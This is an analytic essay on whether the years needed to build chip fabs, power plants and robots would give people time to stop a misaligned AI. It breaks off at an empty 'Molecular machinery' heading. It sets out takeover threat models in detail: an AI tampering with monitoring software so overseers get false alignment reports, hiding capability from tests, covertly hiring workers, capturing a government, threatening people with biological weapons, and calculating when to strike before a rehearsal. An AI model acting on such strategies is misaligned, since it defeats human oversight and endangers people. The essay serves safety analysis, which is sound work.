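# Would the time needed to build factories and power plants give people a chance to stop a misaligned AI?

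## The argument and the reply to it

AI runs on machines that people build, power and repair. Some writers on AI safety argue that an AI system hostile to human interests would therefore need people until it had its own chip factories, power plants, mines and robots. Because these take years to build, they argue, people would have time to notice a takeover in preparation and stop it. This is known here as the window argument. The main objection, the economic reply, is that companies and governments would build the same factories and power plants themselves, for profit and national advantage, so people would not see the construction as a warning.

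### Misalignment, takeover and the point of no return

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its makers and other people want. It need not be conscious or bear anyone ill will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that extra resources, continued operation and freedom of action can help a system finish a task even when none of them is the task itself, though whether a system pursues them depends on its design and the limits around it. The philosophy paper *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which an AI with conflicting goals and the ability to dominate humanity would have a good reason to do so.

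A takeover occurs when AI systems gain control over the world's decisive resources and institutions against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", a definition that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this can happen because people passively cede control or because AI systems actively undermine it. Passive ceding is a difficult case for the window argument, because people who hand over control willingly do not raise an alarm as they do it and discover the loss when they try to take control back.

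The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer regain control. It may pass without any dramatic event, and visible harm may follow years later or never. Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that a takeover might come before economic growth speeds up, in which case people watching GDP for a warning would see nothing unusual.

### Why software needs people

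The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a very powerful AI to everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that the AI would then have killed itself too. People run the power plants that supply data centres with electricity, and they make the replacements for grid parts that break. AI processors last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with a few firms at each step, and much of the know-how exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

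Some of those steps depend on very few companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) names ASML for the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC for manufacturing the most advanced chips, and a small group of Korean and American firms for high-bandwidth memory. It is uncertain how many people the whole system needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute it. That number could fall without any new construction if capable AI comes to need less computing power, a possibility that *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) allows for. AI would then depend less on physical infrastructure, making it more like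 ordinary software in that respect.

This kind of dependence seems to give people power, because they can refuse to supply something the AI cannot replace. Mohseni (2026) calculates how much power in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep if people contributed nothing. It ranges from 0, when the AI depends on people completely, to 1, when it does not need them at all. Suppose the AI cares nothing for human welfare. If it concedes people a share x and they cooperate, it works at full productivity with the remaining 1 − x. If it does without them, it has all the resources but works at productivity θ. It therefore gains from cooperation only while 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will never concede more than 1 − θ. That limit is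 60 percent of the resources at θ = 0.4, 10 percent at θ = 0.9, and zero at θ = 1. The AI's raw capability does not affect the limit, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

People's second kind of leverage in the model is the damage they could do if bargaining broke down. Mohseni measures that damage relative to what the AI can produce, so this leverage shrinks as the AI grows more capable unless the possible damage grows too. Only someone who controls a real chokepoint can hold out for a better deal. Where several groups can supply the same input, they undercut one another, and each ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. Mohseni concludes that leverage gives people time, and recommends that they monitor how far AI still depends on them as well as how capable it is. New fabs (chip factories), power plants and robots would push θ toward 1. The construction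 period matters because people still have something to withhold while it lasts.

### The window argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument needs all of the following.

1. A misaligned AI must have new physical plant before it can dispense with people.
2. That plant takes years to build.
3. People can see the work and understand it as a threat.
4. People would then act, and could succeed.

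The AI Impacts post argues for the first premise, and Cotra accepts a version of it. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would stop working too. By self-sufficient she meant able to maintain and expand themselves if every human disappeared. On the second premise, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical production will take off only after AI has sped up AI research, and more slowly. That implies a lag, but not how long it would last.

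AI Impacts supports the third premise with its own argument that an AI would have to practise running a grid and making chips before it could safely do without people. Otherwise it would be staking its future on untested skills. The AI might easily deceive people about its goals, but it would have much more trouble hiding a working semiconductor industry. Cotra likewise suggests watching for steps toward self-sufficiency as signs of an attempted takeover.

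The fourth premise gets much less attention. The AI Impacts post discusses detection but not whether people would then act. A May 2023 exchange on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Where do you lie on two axes of world manipulability?*, shows why the premise matters. One writer granted that a superintelligent AI might build its own factories, but expected this to take longer and to involve "more action in real world that people might notice". Another replied that anyone who saw this as a serious difficulty must live on a more competent planet, and asked: "who do you expect to notice or raise the alarm?" This writer added that nobody's status would suffer until the very end of the story. The reply is a jibe and offers no evidence, but its writer expected no alarm even supposing that the AI needed new factories. The two disagreed about whether people would notice and raise the alarm, so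 better estimates of construction times would not have settled the dispute.

### The economic reply

The economic reply gives a reason why nobody would raise the alarm, and a more respectable one than human incompetence. It also has premises.

1. The chips, power, robots and automation that would free an AI from human labour also earn money and strengthen states.
2. Companies and governments will therefore build them, and will put the most capable AI they can get in charge of more and more of the work, whether or not that AI is aligned.
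3. So the construction looks much the same whether or not a misaligned AI stands to benefit from it.
4. So the sight of it does not tell people that a takeover is in preparation.

An early version of the reply appears in Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). Karnofsky expected that, by default, people would do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because doing so would be profitable, while misaligned systems behaved well and waited. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt before AI becomes too powerful to control, goes further. It argues that people will "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically", and will by default miss any brief chance to take them back. The AI could also encourage this by manipulating people, as the misaligned system does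 in the scenario *AI 2027*, but the reply does not depend on that.

This reply challenges only half of the third premise of the window argument. Everyone can see a chip factory the size of a small town, but according to the reply, seeing it tells people nothing about the AI. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If a factory boom is just as likely with a well-behaved AI as with a hostile one, seeing the boom doesn't change the odds.

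The reply doesn't contradict the second premise. A fab takes just as long to build whether a chip company orders it for profit or an AI has schemed to get it ordered. The reply even depends on construction going ahead. Proving that a plant takes ten years to build therefore doesn't answer the reply, because those ten years may pass without anything alarming people.

The weak point in the reply is its assumption that the profit motive would lead firms to automate everything. Lee doubts that replacing the remaining people in a fab would be especially profitable, since they may not be what limits its output. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest. If so, ordinary commerce would stop short of making AI self-sufficient, and an AI that wanted to automate the last few percent would have to get people to build things with no obvious business case, which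 would be suspicious. Cotra instead expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to race to automate everything as soon as the technology allows.

### The window as a sum

Whether construction gives people a chance depends on a subtraction:

window = time to completion − (time to notice + time to interpret + time to decide + time to act)

The build time runs from when someone commits to the project until the plant is complete, or until the point of no return if that would come first. In that time, people have to learn that the work exists (noticing), conclude that it is dangerous (interpreting), settle the argument over what to do (deciding), and put the measures into effect (acting). The measures may not take effect until long after someone signs the order. People have time to stop the AI only if these four steps together take less time than the build.

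In a hypothetical case, an AI needs five years to build a complex of fabs, power plants and robot factories. People need four years to recognise the danger and decide to stop the AI, then eighteen months to carry out the decision. Their intervention therefore takes effect six months after the complex starts running. If construction took a year longer, or people decided a year sooner, they would have six months to spare. If the AI sped up construction by a year, the intervention would come eighteen months too late.

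Sienicki and Sienicki state a similar condition for AI safeguards in general. They say safeguards are at risk when important changes in AI systems come faster than people can assess each one and put an adequate response in place. They add that safeguards need not fail even then, since people can postpone a deployment until they are ready. Construction can be postponed too. A regulator can give people more time to respond by holding up a permit before anyone has reached a conclusion about the AI.

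In these terms, the economic reply concerns the time to interpret. Noticing may take no time, because companies announce their building plans, but interpretation may take so long that no realistic construction time makes up for it. Mohseni gives a reason why testing the AI directly might not shorten interpretation much. In the model, if people would halt any highly capable system and hiding capability is easy, every highly capable system hides it, including the aligned ones. A test then can't show how capable a system is or whether it is aligned. The MIRI essay predicts that the time to decide will grow as well, because some expert will always be ready to argue that one more step is safe, and unplugging each new generation of AI will mean giving up more than unplugging the last.

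### Survival, control and the off switch

Even if there is a window, its length may depend on what people are trying to preserve. The option of switching the AI off, human control over the future, and human survival could each be lost at a different time.

People may become unwilling to shut an AI system down while they still physically can, even if no new factory has opened. Karnofsky points out that if an AI revolt became obvious while most servers sat in a few places, people could attack or shut down those places. But the more people use AI, the more they lose by shutting it down. In the MIRI essay's example, a hospital that saves two hundred patients a week with AI and one hundred without it would give up a hundred lives a week by switching it off.

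Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Lee, though far more sceptical about robots, described how that might look, with an AI making the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces following its instructions. Lee hopes people would not put up with this, but thinks it could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do.

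Slow construction protects human survival best, since an AI that killed the people who keep it running would destroy itself. AI Impacts concedes that even this protection holds only for an AI with long-term goals. Survival also would not save people from permanent disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki list as a catastrophe separate from extinction and which people might live through in material comfort. And the protection lasts only as long as the AI depends on people. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

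## What an AI would need before it could do without people

The first premise of the window argument is that a misaligned AI would need new factories and power plants before it could do without people. How much it would have to build depends on whether it must make its own chips from the start or can run for some years on chips that people have already made.

### Self-sufficient AI

In her newsletter post *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) describes what AI systems would have to do to survive and multiply without people. To keep running, they would need robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power plants, the grid, the chips and the buildings that house the chips. To multiply, they might at first fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their code more efficient, but those savings would run out. Robots would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon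 wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and new sources of power. The AI systems would also need a way to transport materials between these sites. In the longer run, they would need substitutes for whatever ran short and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI could know how to do all this and still not be self-sufficient. If people still ran the power plants because nobody had handed the work over, the AI might be unable to build enough robots to save the grid once those people were gone. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption inside the AI industry for more than a couple of years after AI can do the work. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people can be replaced.

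In a later post, Planned Obsolescence measures how close AI is to self-sufficiency in a sector by how much output the sector would lose if all its human workers left. In farming the loss today would be 100 percent, since tractors and combine harvesters need people to run them. AI reaches "adequacy" when the loss first drops below 100 percent, so that machines could produce something on their own. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would go up if the people left. Cotra applies the scale to AI production, meaning chips, fabs, equipment makers and power plants, and places supremacy well past bare self-sufficiency. She notes that adequacy in AI research will be hard to spot, because no company would hand its work to machines that could barely do it. The same should hold for chipmaking, where a fab could pass the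 threshold with its full staff still at work.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never arriving. His median estimate is 50 years.

Lee expects humanoid robots to need 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines, and he doesn't think that prototype exists. He reasons from Starship's delivery robots, which he reported on as a journalist six years before the debate. They are boxes on wheels that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs, human upkeep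 and thin margins explain why.

One requirement is a good robotic hand. Lee says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which the human hand judges with a great many touch sensors. Cotra answers that software may limit robots more than hardware does, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so there would already be robots to run better software. She argues that if production of good robot bodies were doubling every year, people should extrapolate that trend, as they do for solar panels and batteries.

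Lee accepted this for manufacturing costs but not for durability. A human body works for decades, but a robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out. He sees no smooth curve that predicts when this problem will go away. Waymo's cars handled 99 percent of situations correctly about ten years ago, but it was very hard to forecast when they would reach 99.99 percent.

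Lee also doubted that replacing a fab's last workers would pay, but Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and skilled staff are scarce wherever it tries to expand. Denain and Rivière (2026) support her point about demand in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, where they expect a nearly unlimited market for a robot that could replace a manual worker at a fraction of the cost. But they are describing a robot that already works, and Lee's doubts are mostly about whether one will.

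Cotra and Lee nearly agreed on what would settle the matter. Both would watch the number of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands, and Lee would especially watch cost and ease of repair. He said that large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids would change his mind even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She thinks another route is possible, in which a superintelligent AI skips conventional robots and develops tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee thinks that could take decades too.

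### Tacit knowledge

Lee's other objection concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. He asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Consistent with this, the research group Epoch AI reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that most chip designers send their designs to TSMC and don't try to reproduce its know-how.

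Cotra gave two answers. The first is that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating the work is profitable. The second is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first answer depends on firms automating even the obscure jobs. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that many suppliers far up the supply chain have less reason to do so than a chipmaker. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs. The second answer depends on the AI having time to make mistakes, so its existing chips must keep running while it learns.

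### How few people would be enough

Full self-sufficiency is a demanding standard, and Cotra thinks weaker milestones may matter more for policy. In one, people with cameras and earpieces follow an AI's instructions. Cotra's version requires a thousand people with no special training, whereas Lee thought it would take tens of millions.

Cotra then explained that the thousands of people she had in mind would work alongside millions of robots, doing the odd tasks that automation had missed, as people do in the most automated factories today. Lee still said that a few thousand people living in one place wouldn't be enough, because these jobs are scattered across the world. Someone has to climb a telephone pole, crawl under a floor to connect the fibre, or be at a mine in Chile when its machinery needs a person. Lee was unsure whether the number of people needed would be millions or hundreds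 of millions.

A rough calculation suggests why they differ so much. Suppose today's AI systems depend on 30 million workers, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, and robots come to do 99 percent of the work. The rest would still require the equivalent of 300,000 full-time workers, far more than a few thousand. The number of people would be higher still if each remaining task took a few minutes a day but needed someone on site. Robots would have to do about 99.99 percent of the work to reduce the number to thousands, and Lee considers the last fraction of a percent the hardest to predict.

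An AI that needs tens of millions of workers depends on the cooperation of whole societies, but once it needs only thousands or hundreds, Cotra said, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. She would like someone to map each step in producing AI, count the people still needed and track how that number falls.

### Killing everyone without a tested supply chain

AI Impacts argues in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI) that an AI would have to practise running its supply chain before it could do without people. AI Impacts grants that a very capable AI might be able to work out the supply chain for itself, but argues that the AI wouldn't know this beforehand. Even robots with perfect hands wouldn't settle whether it could, since most people have perfectly good hands and still find skilled trades hard to learn.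 If the AI tested its skills in advance, people could catch it doing so. People might also ask for such a test, for instance by telling the AI to design self-replicating space probes, though AI Impacts thinks the danger of that request would be obvious.

The AI might instead enslave or persuade the people who have the skills it needs. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need all the relevant people, who live all over the world and hold different beliefs, and that this is much harder than winning over a few people it chooses. The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone, but does not rule out murder-suicide, which also happens among people.

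A commenter on the post agreed that an AI would need people for at least some time, but complained that the author had missed obvious partial solutions by never trying to solve the problem from the AI's side. The argument also leaves out the risk of waiting. Suppose an AI that acts now has a 20 percent chance of failing to rebuild the supply chain. Rehearsing first removes that risk, but leaves a 30 percent chance that people shut the AI down or a rival AI displaces it in the meantime. If its only goal is to end up in control, it does better to act now. AI Impacts argues that rehearsal is easy to detect. If so, rehearsing is dangerous for the AI, which gives it more reason to act without rehearsing. The argument is strongest when the AI can wait with little risk.

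### Living on existing chips

An AI that acted early would need a good chance of having a working chip factory before its existing chips ran out. The argument that it could rely on the existing stockpile starts from an extreme case in which everyone on Earth has died and one AI with the ability of a brilliant engineer is running on a single chip, wired to a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots. Each time the robots scavenge another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from parts they find. Houses contain graphics cards and data centres contain millions of AI chips, so the AI could take years to rebuild the semiconductor industry.

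How long an AI could take to become independent of people depends on how quickly its chips fail, and the evidence varies widely. A widely repeated estimate is that a data-centre GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI, lasts one to three years. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* attributed it to an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced it to an anonymous investor's post quoting what was probably a paid interview. He contrasts this with Google's claim to have eight-year-old AI chips running at full load, and with a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020.

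The best long record of GPU failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives from it an average GPU life of 2.8 years and a failure rate of 0.3 a year. That rate looks too pessimistic, because it implies that about 60 percent of the GPUs would have failed within three years. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the Titan data, counts only 4,220 first failures among 19,319 GPUs, or 22 percent, although the operators replaced some units before they could fail. Heat made a large difference. GPUs at the top of the cabinets, where the cooling air arrived last, failed more often, while Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that over 95 percent of those at the bottom lasted three years.

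Newer chips run hotter, so records from AI training are more relevant. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s and logged 220 failures of GPUs or their memory in 54 days, or about 9 percent a year according to TrendForce, a market research firm. For a more recent training job with about 32,000 GPUs, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and attributes about 32 percent of them to faults in the GPU or its memory. With the usual eight GPUs per server, that is a lower rate of 3.3 percent per GPU per year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher hardware failure rates at IBM, 2 to 5 percent a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. Without any repairs, a rate of 5 percent a month would disable 46 percent of the hardware in a year.

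Most of these figures count faults, which often leave the chip usable. According to *Leto* (2026), ByteDance cleared 22.7 percent of the failures in 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same hardware, and the share was 73 percent in a study of a smaller cluster. An uncorrectable memory error may disable only a few pages of a GPU's memory.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. If a share *f* of these chips fails each year and nobody makes new ones, the number still working after *t* years is 20 million × (1 − *f*)^*t*.

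| Yearly loss | Basis | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | 16.9 million | 14.3 million | 10.2 million |
| 9% | TrendForce | 12.5 million | 7.8 million | 3.0 million |
| 30% | *GATE* | 3.4 million | 560,000 | 16,000 |
| 46% | *ReviveMoE*, upper figure, no repairs | 920,000 | 42,000 | about 90 |

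The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but chips wear out, so the 20-year figures in the upper rows are probably too high. On the other hand, the stock of chips has grown since late 2025, and an AI that couldn't replace its chips would run them less hard. Tom's Hardware notes that this prolongs a GPU's life.

The AI also wouldn't have to run every chip at once. Suppose it runs one million and stores the other 19 million as spares. At a failure rate of 30 percent a year, it would use 300,000 spares annually, and they would last 63 years. Even at 5 percent a month, they would last about 32 years. Both figures assume that chips don't deteriorate in storage. Whether one million running chips is enough depends on how many each AI worker needs. They could run a million workers around the clock if each needs one chip, but only ten thousand if each needs a hundred.

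Either way, the stockpile could plausibly last for the decades that Lee thinks people would need to restart the fabs. That would give the AI time for the trial and error that Cotra describes, and it could build fabs, wafer plants and quartz mines later instead of needing them beforehand. The AI could also start with a cruder chip industry than today's. Machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons are simpler than ASML's and can print finer detail, but they are far too slow to compete commercially. An AI with no competitors could use a great many of them. Engineers planning industry from scratch also leave chips until late. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, describes a six-stage proposal for self-sustaining industry on the Moon. Solar cells come in the first stage, and the settlement makes all its own electronics only in the last.

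### Power and repair

An AI would need electricity to run its chips, even if it had stockpiled millions of them. If the people who operate the grid disappeared, the grid would probably fail within days, and generators would break down over the following weeks and months. This is the best reason to think that machines would fail quickly without people, and it applies to any AI that hasn't arranged its own power supply.

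The AI wouldn't need a huge supply of electricity. A chip draws about 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data centre's total draw at roughly twice that of its chips. One million chips would therefore need about two gigawatts, compared with 40 for all 20 million. Solar panels last for decades, but the AI would need panels with several times two gigawatts of capacity, plus batteries, to get through nights and winters. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, so somebody would have to rewire them. Existing power plants might help for a while, since their fuel would last longer if they supplied only data centres.

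All of this takes physical labor. In the 32,000-GPU training job, faults in hardware other than GPUs caused nearly half of the interruptions, so an AI relying on its stockpile would have to replace more than GPUs. It would also have to repair its robots. If a robot works for seven days before it breaks and another robot needs two days to fix it, repairs take up two-sevenths of the fleet's working time and the rest is free for other jobs. If the repair takes more than seven days, the fleet can't keep up and shrinks until no working robots are left. Lee's worry about durability therefore applies to the stockpile scenario too, though less severely, because a small fleet could run on scavenged parts for years and wouldn't have to be profitable.

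An AI would therefore need an independent power supply and robots able to repair one another before it could do without people, but it could build a new chip factory later. Without those robots, it would still need people to do the work, whether it paid, deceived or forced them.

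## Takeover routes that need no new construction

An AI that needs people to run its power plants might still control those people. Several writers have described how it could do so with existing computers, weapons, laboratories and workers. If one of these routes worked, people could lose control before anyone started building a factory for the AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that finding but mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. To cause that loss of control, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It could acquire all these abilities without factories or power plants of its own.

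In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that an early takeover attempt would avoid construction, because an AI with great intelligence and little property would prefer actions that require much knowledge and little equipment. He compared this with AI progress, where better software gets more out of every chip already in use, but a better chip design helps only future chips.

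### Control of computers

Shulman expects cyberattacks to come before any physical attack. Training should prevent an AI from using robots to shoot people, so if one did, people must already have lost control of its behaviour. People maintain that control with software that trains the AI, inspects it and monitors its actions. An AI that took over its own servers could tamper with all of this software, and people would keep receiving false reports that alignment was going well.

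Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could manage something like this without being smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. His Cold Takes post estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The estimate assumes that training a system takes far more computing power than running it. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a much lower figure for a real system, about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 running at any one time in August 2025. It adds that copies are cheap, so a shortage of them is unlikely to hold an AI back for long.

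Shulman accepts that even after an AI took over the servers, people could still destroy them until the AI had its own infrastructure or controlled society. But people would no longer have a reliable way of knowing that they should. The AI would also have a reason to hide the takeover, since people would keep supplying its servers as long as nothing seemed wrong. Construction would still have to happen, but people would do it for the AI.

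*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a story by AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, describes an AI called U3 that plants malware throughout its developer's data centres. U3 estimates that people would need nearly six months to remove the malware, a delay the company is unlikely to accept with competitors close behind. A rival AI accuses U3 of being misaligned, but officials ignore the warning because companies that are losing the race have a motive to call the leader reckless. Clymer calls the story a nightmare and says it isn't a prediction. It is useful mainly for showing how people could ignore a correct warning.

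In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects that stories like this give the attacker superhuman abilities and leave everyone else roughly where they are today. He was answering a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. If only the attacker has an AI that is superhuman at finding bugs, the attacker will find plenty, but software developers who have one too can find the bugs before they release the code. Buterin thinks this will eventually favour defenders heavily, though he admits that many very smart people in cybersecurity are less optimistic.

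Shulman's scenario is worse for defenders because their own AI systems are part of the plot. All the systems want a takeover, and those that write security software leave holes in it for the others. Buterin and Shulman therefore disagree less about hacking than about whether people will have capable AI that is really on their side. Buterin's defence requires such AI. It also requires that local authorities outside the leading AI's control run physical security, that the leading AI can't disable all the defences at once, and that it doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

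### Influence over governments

An AI could also gain control through politics. Shulman suggested that it might offer advanced technology to countries that have fallen behind, in return for servers, workers and robots. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman replied that each leader might fear that somebody else would accept first. In the somewhat similar Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, most of the people who overthrew the Aztecs were their local enemies, whom the Spanish gradually subjugated afterwards. But unlike the Spanish, who could live off the land, an AI would need data centres that its opponents could find and cut off.

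The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that takes over one country and rules through a human puppet. The AI would have to act secretly, since nobody would welcome an AI takeover. Taking over every country at once would be much harder, because a method that works on a dictator's court may not work on a democracy. Any delay between takeovers might also allow other AIs to seize other countries.

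Persuading large numbers of people is difficult even for talented politicians. An AI that relied on a front man would depend on that person's loyalty, and the authorities could freeze the AI's money. Shulman agrees that people are quite resistant to persuasion and treats propaganda as one of several tools, none of which is sure to work. Buterin proposes giving people AI assistants that are loyal to them and can find flaws in what a more powerful AI tells them. The assistants might need to reach only politicians, civil servants and some programmers in time, and Buterin reports that many of these people already consult several AIs. But if only a few decision-makers matter, an AI would need to persuade only those few.

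This route could give an AI control without any new factories or power plants. The AI would still need people's work to survive. But an AI in charge of a government could order the missing factories, and the government would then be paying for the construction that, according to the window argument, it would stop.

### Existing weapons and robots

RAND, an American research organisation, warns that once robots are widespread, millions of them could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also thinks that existing security practices could reduce the danger if properly applied. Hijacked robots might injure or intimidate people, but today's robots lack the dexterity and durability to keep a power grid running. An AI that seized them would gain some control but would still depend on people.

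Existing weapons could give an AI more power. According to the forum post, people are unlikely to put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because nuclear forces are very cautious and fear hacking, but an AI that secretly ran a country would also control its arsenal. Shulman thinks an AI could also make an ally's existing weapons far more effective. He says American forces in the two Iraq wars inflicted roughly 100 losses for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were accurate. Better analysis of sensor data might also reveal hidden submarines and truck-mounted missiles, which an opponent would need in order to retaliate.

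Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had outlasted much better-armed opponents. Shulman answered that those opponents could destroy any fixed position but couldn't watch everybody, and had legal and ethical reasons for restraint. An AI could watch people through billions of phones and might have no such scruples. But these advantages would help it only after it dominated a territory militarily.

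Shulman's simplest takeover scenario requires no fighting. People build a largely automated military, and when they later give it an order, it doesn't obey. The AI doesn't have to build the military itself, but it has to wait until people have built it.

### Threats

According to the forum post, people would see an AI building ordinary robotic infrastructure and attack it before it could finish. Shulman describes how the AI might prevent the attack with a biological weapon, which takes far less equipment to make than a nuclear one. An AI that could kill most of humanity this way would have the bargaining position of a superpower. Even if people discovered that it was misbehaving and knew where its servers were, they might not dare to destroy them.

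Patel wondered whether governments would accept enormous casualties rather than lose power permanently. Shulman replied that they would be choosing between certain death now and an uncertain future in which the AI might keep its promises. He doesn't think a threat of mass casualties would be enough to take over the world, but it would gain the AI time to build robots and infrastructure that could outlast humanity. The threat would lengthen the time people need to act, possibly without limit, and the AI could then build openly.

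Karnofsky imagines a less dramatic version, in which human allies buy land and servers for an "AI headquarters". The allies would legally own the property, and it might be unclear for a long time how dangerous the place was. Once the headquarters had enough destructive power, countries would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states today.

A threat to kill everyone is hard to believe from an AI that has no robots and needs people to keep it running. Shulman thinks the AI might accept losing most of its copies if a few survived with equipment that could rebuild industry, but he adds that this equipment would have to be either very large or much more advanced than anything available now. The AI could therefore make a believable threat of total destruction only after a good deal of building or invention. It could threaten less than total destruction much earlier, because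 enough workers would survive to keep its chips and power plants running.

Defenders could weaken the threat too. Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and even simple improvements to people's immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he considers enough to stop even measles from spreading. The defence wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose from an attack that only half worked. But it would have to be in place before an attack, and most buildings don't have the equipment.

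### People as the workforce

An AI that controlled enough people could use them in place of robots. Shulman notes that it could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, and hire people online who didn't know whom they were working for. He adds that nobody could build a nation-sized military this way, even with tens of billions of stolen dollars. People hired covertly might equip a laboratory or rent some servers, but they couldn't supply the labour of a whole economy unless the AI also controlled governments or large companies.

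In Clymer's story, the AI starts with hired workers who take orders through earbuds and believe they have joined an exciting startup. After destroying civilisation with engineered diseases, it rebuilds with recruits and survivors. A reader objected that the 3 percent of humanity still alive couldn't maintain the industry the AI needs. Three percent of eight billion is about 240 million people, many more than the tens of millions that Cotra guessed today's AI systems depend on. But these survivors are starving and scattered, and most of the specialists are dead. If a thousand engineers know how to keep some machine working and 3 percent of them survive, only 30 are left, and they may be on different continents. An AI that took over quietly would keep the workers, engineers and supply chains that it would lose by killing most people.

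The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement expects an AI to "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it develops something better. It would use existing computers to think, existing robots to build better robot factories and existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people. On this account, an AI could become dangerous before it had its own industrial base, though it would eventually have to build one.

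### Molecular machinery

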